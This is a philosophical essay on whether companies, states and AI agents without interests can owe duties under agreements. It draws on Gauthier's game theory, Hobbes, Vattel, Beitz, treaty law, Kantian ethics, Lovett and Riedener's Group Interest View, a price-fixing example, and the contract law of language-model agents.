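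Two companies, Alder and Birch, agree to exchange technical data in a place with no courts. Each can send real data or useless data, and neither will find out what the other sent until it is too late. The numbers measure how well each outcome serves the companies' goals, with Alder's score first.

| | Birch keeps the agreement | Birch breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps the agreement | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
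| Alder breaks it | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alder and Birch are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores one point more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. If both break it for that reason, each scores 1, but if both had kept it, each would have scored 2.

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does what best serves its goals, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser, or conditional cooperator, keeps fair agreements with partners it expects to keep theirs, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximiser. Let p be the share of companies that are conditional cooperators. If the others can't tell which kind Alder is, conditional cooperators will trust it either way. Alder then scores 1 + 2p on average as a straightforward maximiser and 1 + p as a conditional cooperator, so it does better as the kind that cheats. But if everyone can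 see which kind Alder is, nobody will trust it as a straightforward maximiser and it will score 1, while as a conditional cooperator it will still score 1 + p.

Real agents are somewhere in between. Gauthier calls them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Let a be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a conditional cooperator who meets a straightforward maximiser mistakenly trusts it and the maximiser exploits that trust. In every other case, both sides score 1.

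- A conditional cooperator starts from 1. It has a chance pa of gaining a point by cooperating, and a chance (1 − p)q of losing a point to a maximiser. Its average score is 1 + pa − (1 − p)q.
- A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1. It has a chance pq of gaining two points at a cooperator's expense. Its average score is 1 + 2pq.

Being a conditional cooperator pays when its score is higher:

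1 + pa − (1 − p)q > 1 + 2pq

Collecting the terms with q gives pa > (1 + p)q, and dividing both sides by pq gives:

a/q > 1 + 1/p

If half the companies are conditional cooperators, the right-hand side is 3, so successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation.

| Share of conditional cooperators (p) | a/q must be more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 6 |
| 50% | 3 |
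| 100% | 2 |

For example, if a is 0.6 and q is 0.1, their ratio is 6, and a conditional cooperator scores higher than a straightforward maximiser only if more than a fifth of companies are conditional cooperators. If half are, a conditional cooperator scores 1.25 on average and a straightforward maximiser scores 1.1. If a tenth are, the scores are 0.97 and 1.02.

### Does the argument work for companies?

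As Sugden emphasises in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Gauthier's result is therefore conditional. Gauthier admits that cooperating wouldn't benefit the cooperator in "a world of Fooles", but thinks that real people are translucent enough, and cooperators common enough, for it to do so in the real world. Sugden sees signs of strain in this argument, because it begins with perfectly rational players of an abstract game and ends with informal guesses about real people. We can learn little about companies from those guesses.

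The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's "Prisoner's Dilemma" suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than people, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act. If so, *a* would be higher and *q* lower, and Gauthier's argument would work better for Alder than for a human trader. But companies employ people to make the company look trustworthy, and a company that has kept its word for decades may stop when new owners take over.

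A more basic problem is that the calculation treats p as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but argues that the reasoning applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If every company chooses its disposition rationally, Alder can't take the share of cooperators as given, because that share depends on what all the others decide. This objection seems right, but it matters less for companies than for Gauthier's ideal reasoners, since many real companies follow settled policies without recalculating them.

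Even if an agent benefits from being a conditional cooperator, it may not benefit from acting like one. Once Birch has sent its data, Alder would still do better by sending nothing useful. The encyclopedia raises this difficulty about intentions that other players can see, since it is unclear why they should expect anyone to carry out an intention when there is a benefit in ignoring it. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoids the problem by treating it as a matter of design. He asks what sort of computer program would do well in the dilemma if programs could read one another, rather than what an agent should do in it. A program that can't change its strategy can't abandon conditional cooperation when doing so would benefit it. By 2013, Gauthier had stopped defending his theory in terms of constrained maximisation.

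### Would anything be owed?

If Gauthier's argument succeeds, Alder has a reason to keep its agreements, but it doesn't follow that Alder owes this to Birch. If Alder breaks an agreement against its own long-term advantage, it has made a mistake about how to pursue its goals, as it would if it bought the wrong steel. Birch can point out the mistake, but so can a trade journalist, and the calculation of Alder's advantage gives Birch no special standing to complain.

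Two of Danielson's successful programs make this gap clearer. One approximates constrained maximisation. The other, which he calls reciprocal cooperation, cooperates only with partners that would otherwise refuse to cooperate. The two do equally well against themselves, against each other and against programs that always break agreements. But when they meet a program that always keeps agreements, the constrained maximiser cooperates and scores 2, while the reciprocal cooperator exploits it and scores 3. So the reasoning that leads Alder to keep an agreement with a wary partner may also lead it to cheat a trusting one. If Alder owed something to its partners, we would expect a partner's trust to strengthen the duty.

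Gauthier could reply that he is explaining why it is rational to have a morality, and that agents who accept one will come to think of one another as having claims. Human beings may well do this, and they would then have claims on one another partly because they had learned to care about them. It is harder to see what would turn Alder's policy into a duty to Birch if both companies care only about profit.

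The theory also relies less on actual agreements than its name suggests. Sugden explains that when the players can't communicate, Gauthier asks them to do what they would have agreed to if they had bargained rationally. Two shipping companies that had never been in contact might then have a reason not to block each other's boats in a narrow channel. This result is attractive, but it conflicts with the claim that every duty between such agents depends on agreement, because the companies haven't agreed to anything. A hypothetical bargain also may not settle what to do, since rational bargainers might have agreed either that both companies keep left or that both keep right.

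### Can goals fix a fair starting point?

Gauthier says that a conditional cooperator should keep only agreements that are close to fair and capture nearly all the possible gain. He calls this "narrow" compliance. A "broadly" compliant agent keeps any agreement that leaves it even slightly better off than it would be without cooperation, and others will take advantage of that. If Birch were known to be broadly compliant, Alder could charge $69,000 for the parts and leave Birch with a gain of $1,000.

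Whether a deal is fair depends on the starting point. Gauthier adds a condition, the "Lockean proviso", that nobody may improve their own bargaining position by making another bargainer's worse. Under this proviso, Alder has to return the mould before the talks begin, so each company gains $15,000 from the deal.

Bargainers have to respect the proviso before they can bargain fairly, so it isn't the result of an agreement. Gauthier defends it by arguing that rational agents wouldn't keep agreements made on worse terms, so anyone who wants reliable partners has a reason to respect it. This is doubtful when one side is desperate. If Birch needs the mould by Friday to avoid bankruptcy, it may do better to accept Alder's terms and keep to them.

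The proviso also relies on the idea of making someone worse off. For people, we can ask whether they are poorer, hungrier or less free. If nothing is good or bad for Birch, "worse off" can only mean that its goals are less well satisfied. This definition is workable for a company whose goal is profit. Taking the mould cost Birch $12,000, so it left Birch worse off.

But designers could give a purchasing program a much stranger goal, such as being the only buyer in its market. Every sale Alder made to another customer would then set the program back by its own standard. Gauthier excludes most goals of this kind by assuming that bargainers take no interest in how the others fare. This assumption simplifies the theory, but it needs a justification. With a jealous human being, we can say that a rival's success does them no real harm, even if they hate it. That reason would exclude all of the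 program's goals, because by hypothesis no setback to them harms it. We need another way to choose which of its goals count, and the obvious one is to ask which goals matter to the people it serves. So goals can fix a starting point, but they don't show that it is fair.

### States without a common power

States are the best real test of the claim that every duty between such agents depends on agreement. They make agreements without a world government to enforce them, and they existed before most of the treaties that now bind them. If an upstream state poisons a river that flows into a downstream state, and the two have never signed a treaty, has the upstream state wronged its neighbour?

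In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that no action can be unjust where there has been no covenant, and he describes kings as facing one another in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons ready. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also held that a promise resting on trust alone isn't really a promise, because it is irrational to perform first without some assurance that the other side will perform too. Between individuals, a sovereign provides that assurance by punishing those who break their word. Sovereigns have nobody above them to do this, so on a strict reading their treaties are as fragile as promises made in a war of all against all.

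Yet Hobbes doesn't think that the duty to keep covenants comes from a covenant. It is a law of nature, which for him means something that reason requires for self-preservation. He also replies to the Foole that even in a state of war it is irrational to betray one's allies, because nobody survives alone and nobody wants a known traitor as an ally. A state can reason in this way too. But Hobbes judges the rivalry of sovereigns by its effects on their subjects. He thinks it causes less misery than a war between individuals would, because sovereigns protect their subjects' work while they threaten one another. In his theory, peace is rational because it preserves human lives.

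The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel gives the opposite answer about the river. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), he treats nations as free persons in a state of nature, with duties to one another that don't depend on any treaty. They must not injure each other, and they should help each other when they can do so without neglecting themselves. But many of these natural duties are too indefinite to enforce without a treaty. For example, a nation ought to trade with others, but it may judge for itself whether a particular trade suits it, so another nation can't insist on trading until the two have a treaty. The upstream state therefore wrongs its neighbour if it poisons the river, but it owes its neighbour a fixed quantity of water only if it has agreed to provide it.

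This division is sensible, and it would also explain why Alder may not wreck Elm's business but needn't sell Elm any parts. Its weak point is the comparison between nations and persons. Vattel thought that a nation should aim at its own preservation and perfection, and that it had duties to itself. If we take this literally, states have interests, so we can't learn anything from it about agents that have none.

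The American political theorist Charles Beitz rejects the comparison. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), he argues that states aren't sources of ends as persons are, and that being a state doesn't by itself give them a right to be left alone. A state's claim against interference derives from the claims of its people, and the strength of that claim depends on how justly its institutions treat them. On this view, the upstream state did have a duty before any treaty, but the duty concerned the people who drink from the river. Beitz also denies that states are in Hobbes's predicament, because they differ enormously in power, depend on one another economically, and can often count on others to keep to the rules without a world government.

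Beitz's view is easier to defend than Vattel's if states have no welfare of their own. One uncomfortable consequence is that a state that terrorises its people loses much of its standing, so other states might seem free to break their treaties with it. Beitz can say that they should still keep treaties that protect its people, such as an agreement to supply medicines. He would find it harder to explain what they owe the regime under a treaty that doesn't protect its people, such as one about embassy parking.

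### What states have agreed about agreements

Treaty law shows which duties states recognise, though it can't prove that those duties are moral. Some of it fits the agreement-only claim very well. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. An obligation binds that state only if it accepts in writing, but the parties may presume that it agrees to a right until it indicates otherwise.

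Other articles fit the agreement-only claim less well. A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it won't join. The signature triggers this duty, so a defender of the claim can call it a small agreement made on the way to a larger one. The defender can less easily say this about Article 43, under which a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duty that international law imposes on it independently of the treaty. A rule that began in a treaty can also bind outsiders if it becomes a custom. The defender could say that states consent to customs by going along with them, but many customs already exist when a new state forms, and it had no chance to reject them.

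Under Article 53, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a "peremptory norm", a rule that permits no exceptions. The article lists no examples, but the usual ones include the bans on genocide, slavery and wars of aggression. Two states therefore can't make a binding treaty to trade in slaves, even if both consent freely. This doesn't quite refute the claim that every duty depends on agreement, because the article defines these norms as ones that "the international community of States as a whole" has accepted. On that definition, they rest on a kind of general consent. But two states can't release each other from such a norm as they could from an ordinary agreement, and only another norm of the same kind can change it. The ban on slavery might also bind states that never accepted it, in which case their duty would rest on the consent of other states.

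Under Article 60, if one party to a two-party treaty seriously violates it, the other may suspend or end it. If the downstream state stops paying for water, for example, the upstream state can stop supplying it. The treaty doesn't lapse automatically, so the innocent party can choose instead to require the violator to keep to it. We would expect these rules if each state owed performance to the other in return for the other's performance.

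However, the same article makes an exception for provisions that protect human beings in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals. If one side in a war tortures its prisoners, the other side may not suspend its own promise to treat prisoners decently. That duty continues because of the prisoners, who never signed the treaty. If each state owed decent treatment only to the other, it is hard to see why the duty should continue, since between the two states the torturer has lost any right to complain.

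## Are the duties really owed to the people affected?

On the effects-based account, every duty between agents without interests is like a state's duty to treat enemy prisoners decently. The state may have promised the other state that it would do so, but it has the duty for the prisoners' sake. Likewise, Alder's duty to deliver the parts concerns Birch, but Alder owes it to the people who stand to lose, or to no one in particular.

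### Kant's distinction

This account needs Immanuel Kant's distinction between duties to someone and duties regarding them. Kant thought that we have duties regarding animals, such as not being cruel to them, but no duties to them. Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, explains that for Kant a duty to someone "is moral constraint by that subject's will". Both parties must therefore recognise the same moral law, so that each can hold the other to it. A horse can't do this, so on Kant's view we should treat it with sympathy and gratitude only because we have a duty to ourselves to cultivate these feelings.

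Kant's reasoning doesn't clearly put Birch in the same position as the horse. In a passage that *Kant's Treatment of Animals* quotes, he says that anyone who puts us under a duty must be a person, and must be someone we can encounter in experience. If French and Pettit are right about companies, Birch can understand a moral demand and make one, which is more than a horse can do. A Kantian who agreed with them might have to accept that Alder has duties to Birch. (The second condition is awkward, though. We can visit Birch's factory and meet its staff, but it isn't obvious that we can ever meet Birch.)

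A defender of the effects-based account will instead want to draw the line between things that can fare well or badly and things that can't. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard uses that line to extend Kant's ethics to animals. If I go to buy coffee, I expect other people not to block my way needlessly. Korsgaard argues that I treat my goal as important because the coffee is good for me, not because I chose it rationally. To be consistent, I must also give weight to what is good for any other creature. That includes dogs, but it doesn't include Birch if nothing is good for Birch.

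Korsgaard says we can owe a duty to someone in two senses. They may be an authority who helped make the moral law that binds us, or the law may give them a right by protecting them. We owe duties to dogs only in the second sense. Müller objects that Korsgaard has only renamed what Kant would have called duties regarding dogs. Unlike a dog, Birch may be able to make demands but has no interests of its own to protect. Birch's workers can make demands and also have interests to protect, so even a strict Kantian can accept duties to them. The difficulty is that Alder never promised them anything.

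### Why the members can't simply replace the company

On the simplest version of the account, whenever Alder seems to owe something to Birch, it really owes it to some of Birch's members. Lovett and Riedener call this view individualism and reject it in *Group Agents and Moral Status* (2021). They imagine someone who has promised the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme. If everyone who worked there at the time has since left, that person still seems to owe the programme to Oxford, not to the people who left. Perhaps no member accepted a promise made to them personally, because they all thought they were accepting it for the university. Someone who broke the promise also couldn't fully make up for it by stocking the members' private wine collections.

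These objections apply equally to Birch. Alder couldn't settle its debt by sending a hamper to each of Birch's workers.

Lovett and Riedener also reject the opposite approach, which tries to explain these duties by features of the organisation alone. They observe that organisations seem to have a fragmented moral status. We can apparently owe them gratitude for their help or the keeping of a promise, but Goldman Sachs has no moral right to vote, and breaking up Standard Oil, the American oil monopoly, was nothing like killing a person. If moral claims came from being a rational agent, Goldman should get the vote and Standard Oil should have had a weighty right to life. If they came from having a welfare, organisations would have either all the claims that people have or none, depending on whether they have a welfare.

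One could combine the two explanations by saying that agency gives organisations a claim to gratitude and to having promises kept, while only welfare gives anyone a right to life or a vote. Lovett and Riedener think this is ad hoc, because ending an agent's existence interferes with its choices at least as much as breaking a promise to it does. If agency supports one claim, it should support the other.

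This argument is good but not conclusive. Gilbert could reply that Birch's claim comes from a commitment it made jointly with Alder, and that Goldman has made no such commitment with the electorate. Being an agent would then be necessary but not sufficient for Birch to acquire claims. This reply would explain promises without implying that companies should have the vote. It wouldn't explain gratitude, and Gilbert doesn't say that the resulting obligation is a moral one.

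### The interest in doing things together

Lovett and Riedener call their own solution the Group Interest View. It builds on the interest theory of rights. A person has a claim if her legitimate interest in what someone else does is much weightier than the legitimate interests on the other side. They think organisations never have claims, because organisations aren't conscious and so have no welfare. But they think people have a distinctive interest in taking part in successful group agency. For example, it is good for a chef to help run a successful restaurant with friends, beyond the pleasure of their company.

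They defend this interest in three steps. First, they argue that successful agency is valuable in itself, somewhat as the Grand Canyon is. Second, organisations can be especially impressive agents. For example, Standard Oil refined 91 per cent of the oil in the United States, and the Galveston Orphans Home looked after thousands of children over a century. Third, it is good for people to take part in valuable things.

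If Alder breaks its promise, Birch can't rely on its expectations and is less likely to succeed in what it does. This is bad for the people who take part in Birch, so Alder owes it to them to deliver. Their claim is that Alder deliver to Birch, so hampers wouldn't satisfy it. The claim passes to new staff when old staff leave. The view also explains why Alder shouldn't delete the order book of Elm, with which it had no agreement, because doing so spoils what Elm's people are doing together. It also explains why a court could break up Standard Oil. John D. Rockefeller had an interest in the survival of his grand project, but the opposing interests of consumers and competitors were weightier.

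The view is less convincing when we ask who has these claims. Lovett and Riedener say that taking part in a group is good only for people who do so willingly, so an enslaved chef gains nothing from the restaurant's success. They count shareholders as members of a company, but they define participation as helping to make the group's decisions or carry them out. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns a few shares in Birch does neither, so she seems to have no claim of this kind, even though she loses money if Alder breaks the agreement. Yet a clerk who enjoys working at Birch has such a claim even if he loses nothing. Lovett and Riedener allow that other interests matter too. In an ordinary sale of machine parts, the wages and dividends probably matter more than the pleasure of belonging to an impressive agent.

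### Treating a company as if it mattered

*Zombies Incorporated* compares companies to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave like us but feel nothing. Leffler, who wrote the paper, doubts that complex and sophisticated action is valuable in itself, and remarks that "less is often more".

Leffler distinguishes two kinds of moral patienthood. Something is "respectable" if its status limits what we may do to it for our own benefit. It is merely "notable" if we have to take some notice of it but our interests determine how. A species of bacteria might be notable because it belongs to an ecosystem we ought to preserve. We could still wipe it out if it threatened to become dangerous to people and a safer species could replace it. Leffler thinks companies are notable at most. Perhaps IKEA deserves some notice as a cultural monument, but we may let a firm that makes horrible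 toothpaste fail.

It can still be useful to treat companies as if they deserved more, which Leffler calls bluffing. Adults do this when they blame a small child for eating a sweet that the child couldn't resist, hoping for better behaviour next time. Similarly, people who pay a company's bills on time help build trust between the company's members and the community. Leffler therefore thinks it makes sense to say that we ought to repay our debts to companies, so long as human interests come first "when things get real".

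A bluff may stop working once people recognise it. If Alder's directors believe that Birch's claim is only a useful pretence, they have little reason to respect it when nobody is watching. A defender of Leffler's view can replace the bluff with an open policy. Everyone could know that companies' claims exist for people's benefit and still agree that people do better when companies take these claims seriously. This policy is more stable, but it is close to Raz's later explanation of why institutions can make promises. Like that explanation, it has to deal with promises that are no use to anyone.

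### Why can Birch's board release Alder?

Suppose Birch's board cancels the order as a favour to Alder. Alder is then free of its duty, despite objections from the workers who were going to use the parts. If Alder owed the parts to the workers, it seems strange that somebody else could cancel the duty. On Hart's will theory, this would show that Alder owes the parts to Birch, because Birch controls the duty.

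But we also owe duties to small children, who can't waive them. Sreenivasan (2005), in *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights*, adds the case of an adult in a coma, and notes that such right-holders may be better off if someone else can waive the duty. Birch's people may be in a similar position, since a company that had to consult every worker and shareholder before changing an order could hardly trade. *Rights' Elusive Relation to Powers* goes further and argues that third parties can do something parallel to everything a right-holder can do, including waiving a duty and forgiving a breach. If so, we can't tell whom Alder owes the parts to by asking who can release it. The board's power to release Alder doesn't prove that the parts are owed to Birch, but it doesn't support the workers' claim to them either.

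The comparison with a coma patient also has limits. Her guardian is supposed to act for her good, but Birch's board may release Alder for reasons that do nothing for the workers. The workers are also competent adults who could have been consulted. Shareholders have more say than the workers, but not over the outcome. Stein's *Rights Architecture For Legal Organizations* describes the company as the primary holder of its rights and shareholders as having "participatory rights", which protect their part in its decision-making. In a derivative suit, shareholders enforce the company's rights, not their own.

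The Group Interest View offers a better reply. If the people at Birch have an interest in Birch carrying out its plans, they have a stake in the parts only while Birch plans to use them. A breach by Alder frustrates Birch's plan, whereas a release is Birch's own act and changes the plan. This explains why the board can release Alder but an individual worker can't. It also explains why a release shouldn't count if Alder has bribed a director to grant it, since the director is then misusing Birch for private ends.

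This reply doesn't cover people outside the company. Suppose the parts are for hospital ventilators, nobody else can supply them, and patients will die without them. Birch's board can cancel the order, but Alder may still have a duty to get the parts to someone who can use them. This seems right because the board can waive claims that depend on Birch's plans, but the patients' claim to help doesn't depend on them.

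### Which people?

A defender of the effects-based account also has to say which people Alder owes the parts to, since a breach can affect many. Sreenivasan gives the example of a man who promises his brother that he will pay their sister £100, which she will spend on her child. The child would benefit, but the man does not owe the child the money.

The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, who defends the interest theory, tries to exclude the child with a test adapted from Bentham. You have a claim if proving that you suffered some loss would be enough to prove that the other person broke the duty. If the sister didn't get £100 from the promisor, he broke his promise. If the child didn't get a present, he may still have kept it, because the sister may have spent the money on something else. Sreenivasan asks how this test gives a claim to the brother, who received the promise.

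The test has an even more awkward result for Birch, because it rules out everyone with interests and leaves only Birch, which has none. Proof that Birch never received the parts is enough to show that Alder broke its duty, but proof that the workers stood idle isn't, because a power cut might have stopped the machines. The smaller dividend and the delay to the customer might also have had other causes. Lovett and Riedener could say that the loss to Birch's people is that Birch didn't get what Alder promised it. That loss would pass the test, but only because its description includes the breach.

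The defender may do better to stop looking for a precise list. They can say that Alder has a duty because of everyone who stands to lose, but that only some of those people, such as those who planned their work around the delivery, can complain that Alder wronged them in particular.

### A breach that harms nobody

Suppose Alder doesn't deliver, but another supplier offers Birch identical parts the same morning for $45,000. Birch saves $5,000, no worker is idle and no customer waits. Lovett and Riedener are right that agents can generally succeed only if they can rely on their expectations, but in this case Birch succeeds even though Alder didn't deliver as expected.

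One answer is that Alder took a risk with other people's interests. If there was a one-in-four chance that Birch would find no other supplier and lose $20,000, Alder exposed Birch's people to an expected loss of $5,000. They can complain about this even though nothing went wrong, just as pedestrians can complain about a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. But if Alder knew for certain that the other supplier was about to call, it took no such risk.

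Lovett and Riedener discuss a theory on which we owe it to others not to do the kinds of thing that tend to harm people, even when a particular act is harmless. Breaking commercial agreements presumably tends to harm people, so the theory might cover this case. But it is hard to see why the general tendency should matter to a board that knows its case is an exception.

They also suggest a fallback in case the interest theory of rights is false. Perhaps hindering a group without good reason infringes the autonomy of the people who act through it. A stranger who sleeps in your house while you are away infringes your control over it, even if he leaves it cleaner. Two partners who chose a supplier together might have a similar complaint if the supplier ignored their choice. Like Fried's theory, though, this does little to explain a duty owed to the retired teacher.

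If none of these answers applies, the defender should accept that the breach wrongs nobody. This weakens the account less than it seems to, because companies can rarely be sure that a breach will do no harm, and a board that stands to profit from one is a poor judge of whether it will.

### People on both sides

Alder has workers and owners too, and some investors may hold shares in both companies. When Cedar made its higher offer, Alder stood to gain more by selling to Cedar and paying Birch nothing than Birch stood to lose. If we consider only how much each company's people have at stake, the interests of Alder's people outweigh those of Birch's.

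Compensation is even harder to justify. Once Alder has sold the parts, paying Birch $20,000 just moves money from one group of people to another. Lovett and Riedener require an interest to be much weightier than the interests against it, and $20,000 isn't obviously worth much more to Birch's people than to Alder's. Birch's people therefore seem to have no claim to the money under this test.

Lovett and Riedener could answer that the interest Alder's people have in profiting from a broken promise doesn't count because it isn't legitimate. They argue similarly about gratitude. A lawyer who grew up happily in the Galveston Orphans Home ought to want it to survive, so her wish to keep her money doesn't count against its staff's interest in her help. But there they rely on a separate principle, that we have reason to want valuable things to do well if their value has benefited us. If the interest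 of Alder's people is illegitimate only because Alder had a duty to deliver, the answer assumes the duty it is supposed to explain.

A better answer is to compare rules instead of individual breaches. If companies could abandon an agreement whenever their own people stood to gain more than the other side's would lose, nobody could rely on deliveries when making plans. Alder's workers would also suffer whenever a steel supplier found a better customer. People on both sides are better off under a rule that companies must deliver or pay compensation. Alder's board can follow that rule without finding out whether Birch's shareholders are richer than its own.

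This makes the account much more like theories of promising that rely on a shared practice, and like them, it has difficulty explaining why a breach wrongs anyone in particular. The defender can reply that the rule protects different people on different occasions, and that this time it was protecting the people who depended on Birch.

### Nobody behind the company

In a 1986 story that Reyes (2021) retells, Dan-Cohen imagines that an entrepreneur called Rupert Personless and his partners set up Personless Corporation to make widgets. The company hires workers, runs several factories and sells shares to the public. Suppose it then buys back all its shares and replaces its staff with machines. This is less fanciful now than it was in 1986. In *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern argues that business law already allows software to have legal personhood or something very close to it, so non-human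 agents could eventually run entire companies.

Nobody takes part in Personless any more, so the Group Interest View gives no reason to keep a promise to it. But the company still has customers. If Alder fails to send it steel, builders who need widgets will have to wait. The effects-based account requires only that a company's dealings affect someone, not that people take part in the company. But the builders, like the sister's child, are only remotely connected to the agreement, so Alder's duty may be owed to no one in particular.

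If the company has no customers either, and its dealings affect nobody, the account implies that Alder owes nothing. The defender should accept this, because the same conclusion seemed right about the two companies that sent each other random numbers.

A more common problem is that the people behind an agent don't take part willingly. Lovett and Riedener discuss China's Great Leap Forward, when the state had citizens melt down their pots and pans in backyard furnaces to make steel. They suspect most people took part out of fear, and so gained nothing from being part of what the state did. The rulers took part willingly, but Lovett and Riedener consider their interest illegitimate because the state's success denied other citizens self-government. On this view, nobody's interest in group agency gives us a duty to keep promises to an autocracy.

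This may be acceptable for a treaty about embassy parking, but it would be terrible for one that supplies a city with water. The people in that city need water whether or not they support the government, though, and this ordinary interest is enough to explain why the other state should keep the treaty.

### A price-fixing agreement

The agreement-based and effects-based accounts usually imply the same duties for companies, because keeping an agreement usually helps more people than it hurts. Their implications differ when two companies agree to do something that harms everyone else.

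Suppose Maple and Oak are the only makers of a certain pump. Each pump costs $8 to make, and the companies agree to raise the price from $10 to $12.

| | Price of $10 | Price of $12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps sold | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | −100,000 |
| Profit on each pump | $2 | $4 | +$2 |
| Total profit of both companies | $2.0 million | $3.6 million | +$1.6 million |

Buyers who still get a pump pay $2 more for each one, which costs them $1.8 million. Another 100,000 pumps go unsold, although people would have paid between $10 and $12 for them. If the amounts they would have paid are spread evenly over that range, these people lose an average of $1 per pump by not buying at $10, or $100,000 in total. Together, the two groups lose $1.9 million, which is $300,000 more than the companies gain.

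Maple and Oak share the market equally, so each makes an extra $800,000. Then Oak openly goes back to $10, and Maple has to follow. Has Oak wronged Maple?

On the simplest agreement-based account, Oak violated a duty to Maple, because the companies agreed on $12 and Oak broke the agreement without Maple's consent. A supporter can add that Oak had a stronger duty to its buyers and was right to break the agreement, much as Gilbert thinks that people who agree to do something wicked are bound by the agreement but shouldn't keep it. On the effects-based account, Oak didn't owe Maple or its people the higher price. Maple's staff and shareholders had an interest in the extra $800,000, but the buyers' interests outweighed it, as consumers' interests did in the case of Standard Oil.

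The effects-based verdict is more plausible. When people break a promise to fulfill a more important duty, they usually owe the other person an apology or at least a warning, but it is hard to believe that Oak owes Maple an apology for no longer overcharging the public.

Supporters of the agreement-based account could avoid this result by saying agreements to harm outsiders don't bind. Many people would say the same about an agreement between two burglars, so the exception isn't arbitrary when applied to companies. But the exception makes the duty depend on the buyers' interests as well as on the agreement.

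A secret breach seems worse. Suppose Oak assures Maple that it is still charging $12 but charges $11, and takes 200,000 sales from Maple while total sales stay the same. Oak now sells 650,000 pumps at a profit of $3 each and makes $1.95 million, $150,000 more than under the agreement. Maple sells 250,000 and makes $1 million, $800,000 less. Oak's buyers save $650,000. The gains and losses cancel out, yet many people would feel that Oak had cheated Maple.

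The effects-based account can explain some of this feeling. Oak's sales director lied to a person at Maple, and may have wronged that person even though they were both helping to cheat the public. But the $800,000 came from overcharging buyers, so Maple's people had no good claim to keep it. Someone who still thinks Oak wronged Maple itself has a reason to prefer the agreement-based account.

The accounts also differ about who can end a duty. Suppose Maple and Oak had agreed instead to stop using a solvent that makes some of their customers ill. A year later, both boards decide that the safer solvent is too expensive, and each releases the other from the agreement. On the agreement-based account, neither company owes the other anything further. On the effects-based account, both should keep using the safer solvent, because they owed that to their customers before the agreement and neither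 board can waive the duty on the customers' behalf.

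## What binds AI agents that make agreements with each other?

Alder and Birch agreed on the machine parts through two directors who understood what they were saying. Companies can now use software for such conversations. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, asks what follows if nobody in the conversation understands anything. In his example, one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replies, "You got a deal!" The question is whether the first model now owes the second 1,000 widgets.

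It matters whether the models have principals, meaning people or organisations on whose behalf they act. Toomey's two models have none. They produce text for each other, and nobody has a stake in it. If two companies, Alder and Birch, were using the models, the text could be identical, but both companies would have a stake in the result.

### Can two language models make a contract?

Under the objective theory of contract law, a contract depends on what the parties said and did, not on what they privately meant. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Zehmer signed a paper selling his farm and later insisted that he had been drunk and joking. The court held him to the sale because he had seemed serious. The exchange about the widgets also seems serious, so the theory appears to imply that a court should enforce it.

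Toomey thinks this result is absurd, and that it shows how we should understand the theory. Following the legal scholar Larry Solan, he treats the theory as a rule of evidence. A man who regrets selling his farm has a reason to say he was joking, so courts look at how he behaved to find out what he and the buyer really agreed. If neither party has a mind, there is no real agreement for courts to find.

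Toomey gives two arguments against enforcing such "zombie" agreements. The first is that the exchange may not mean anything. Some philosophers of language hold that the meaning of an utterance is whatever the speaker is trying to communicate, and Toomey thinks that a language model isn't trying to communicate anything. Others hold that a sentence has a literal meaning no matter who produces it. He argues that even they accept that words communicate something only if they come from a source with intentions. For example, if clouds happened to form the words of an offer, nobody would have made an offer.

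The comparison with clouds doesn't suit every program. A selling program can check its stock before it makes an offer, lower its price when the buyer hesitates and set the widgets aside once the buyer accepts. Someone who thinks meaning depends on how words guide behaviour could say that such an offer means something. The argument also has little force when the programs have principals, because the principals' intentions can give an offer meaning, just as a shopkeeper's intentions give meaning to a price label.

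Toomey's other argument is stronger. He claims that every good reason for enforcing contracts refers to the mental states of persons, whether it is respect for their autonomy, protection for those who rely on a promise or concern for their relationships. Most theories of promising had the same difficulty with Alder and Birch, and Gilbert's, the main exception, doesn't yield a moral duty. So Toomey seems to be right about two models that act for nobody. Their exchange is much like that of the two ownerless companies that sent each other random numbers.

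### When somebody has deployed the agents

Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, accepts most of Toomey's theory but thinks his example is too easy, because courts will rarely see two models that aren't working for anyone. Hoffman adds that legislatures have already dealt with the more realistic cases. Forty-nine US states have adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Under section 14, a contract can arise from "the interaction of electronic agents of the parties", even if no human knew what the agents were doing. According to the official comment, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". The drafters' example is a carmaker whose computer orders goods from a supplier's computer, which confirms the order and processes the shipment.

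Section 14 covers only electronic agents "of the parties". The Act defines a transaction as something between persons, including companies, and the comment describes an electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own". So if Alder's program sells parts to Birch's program, Alder owes Birch the parts and neither program owes anything. If two programs have no principals, there are no parties and the section doesn't apply, so the statute doesn't contradict Toomey about his own example. For cases with principals, he fairly calls attributing a program's acts to its principal a fiction that needs its own justification, because a statute by itself shows only that a legal duty exists.

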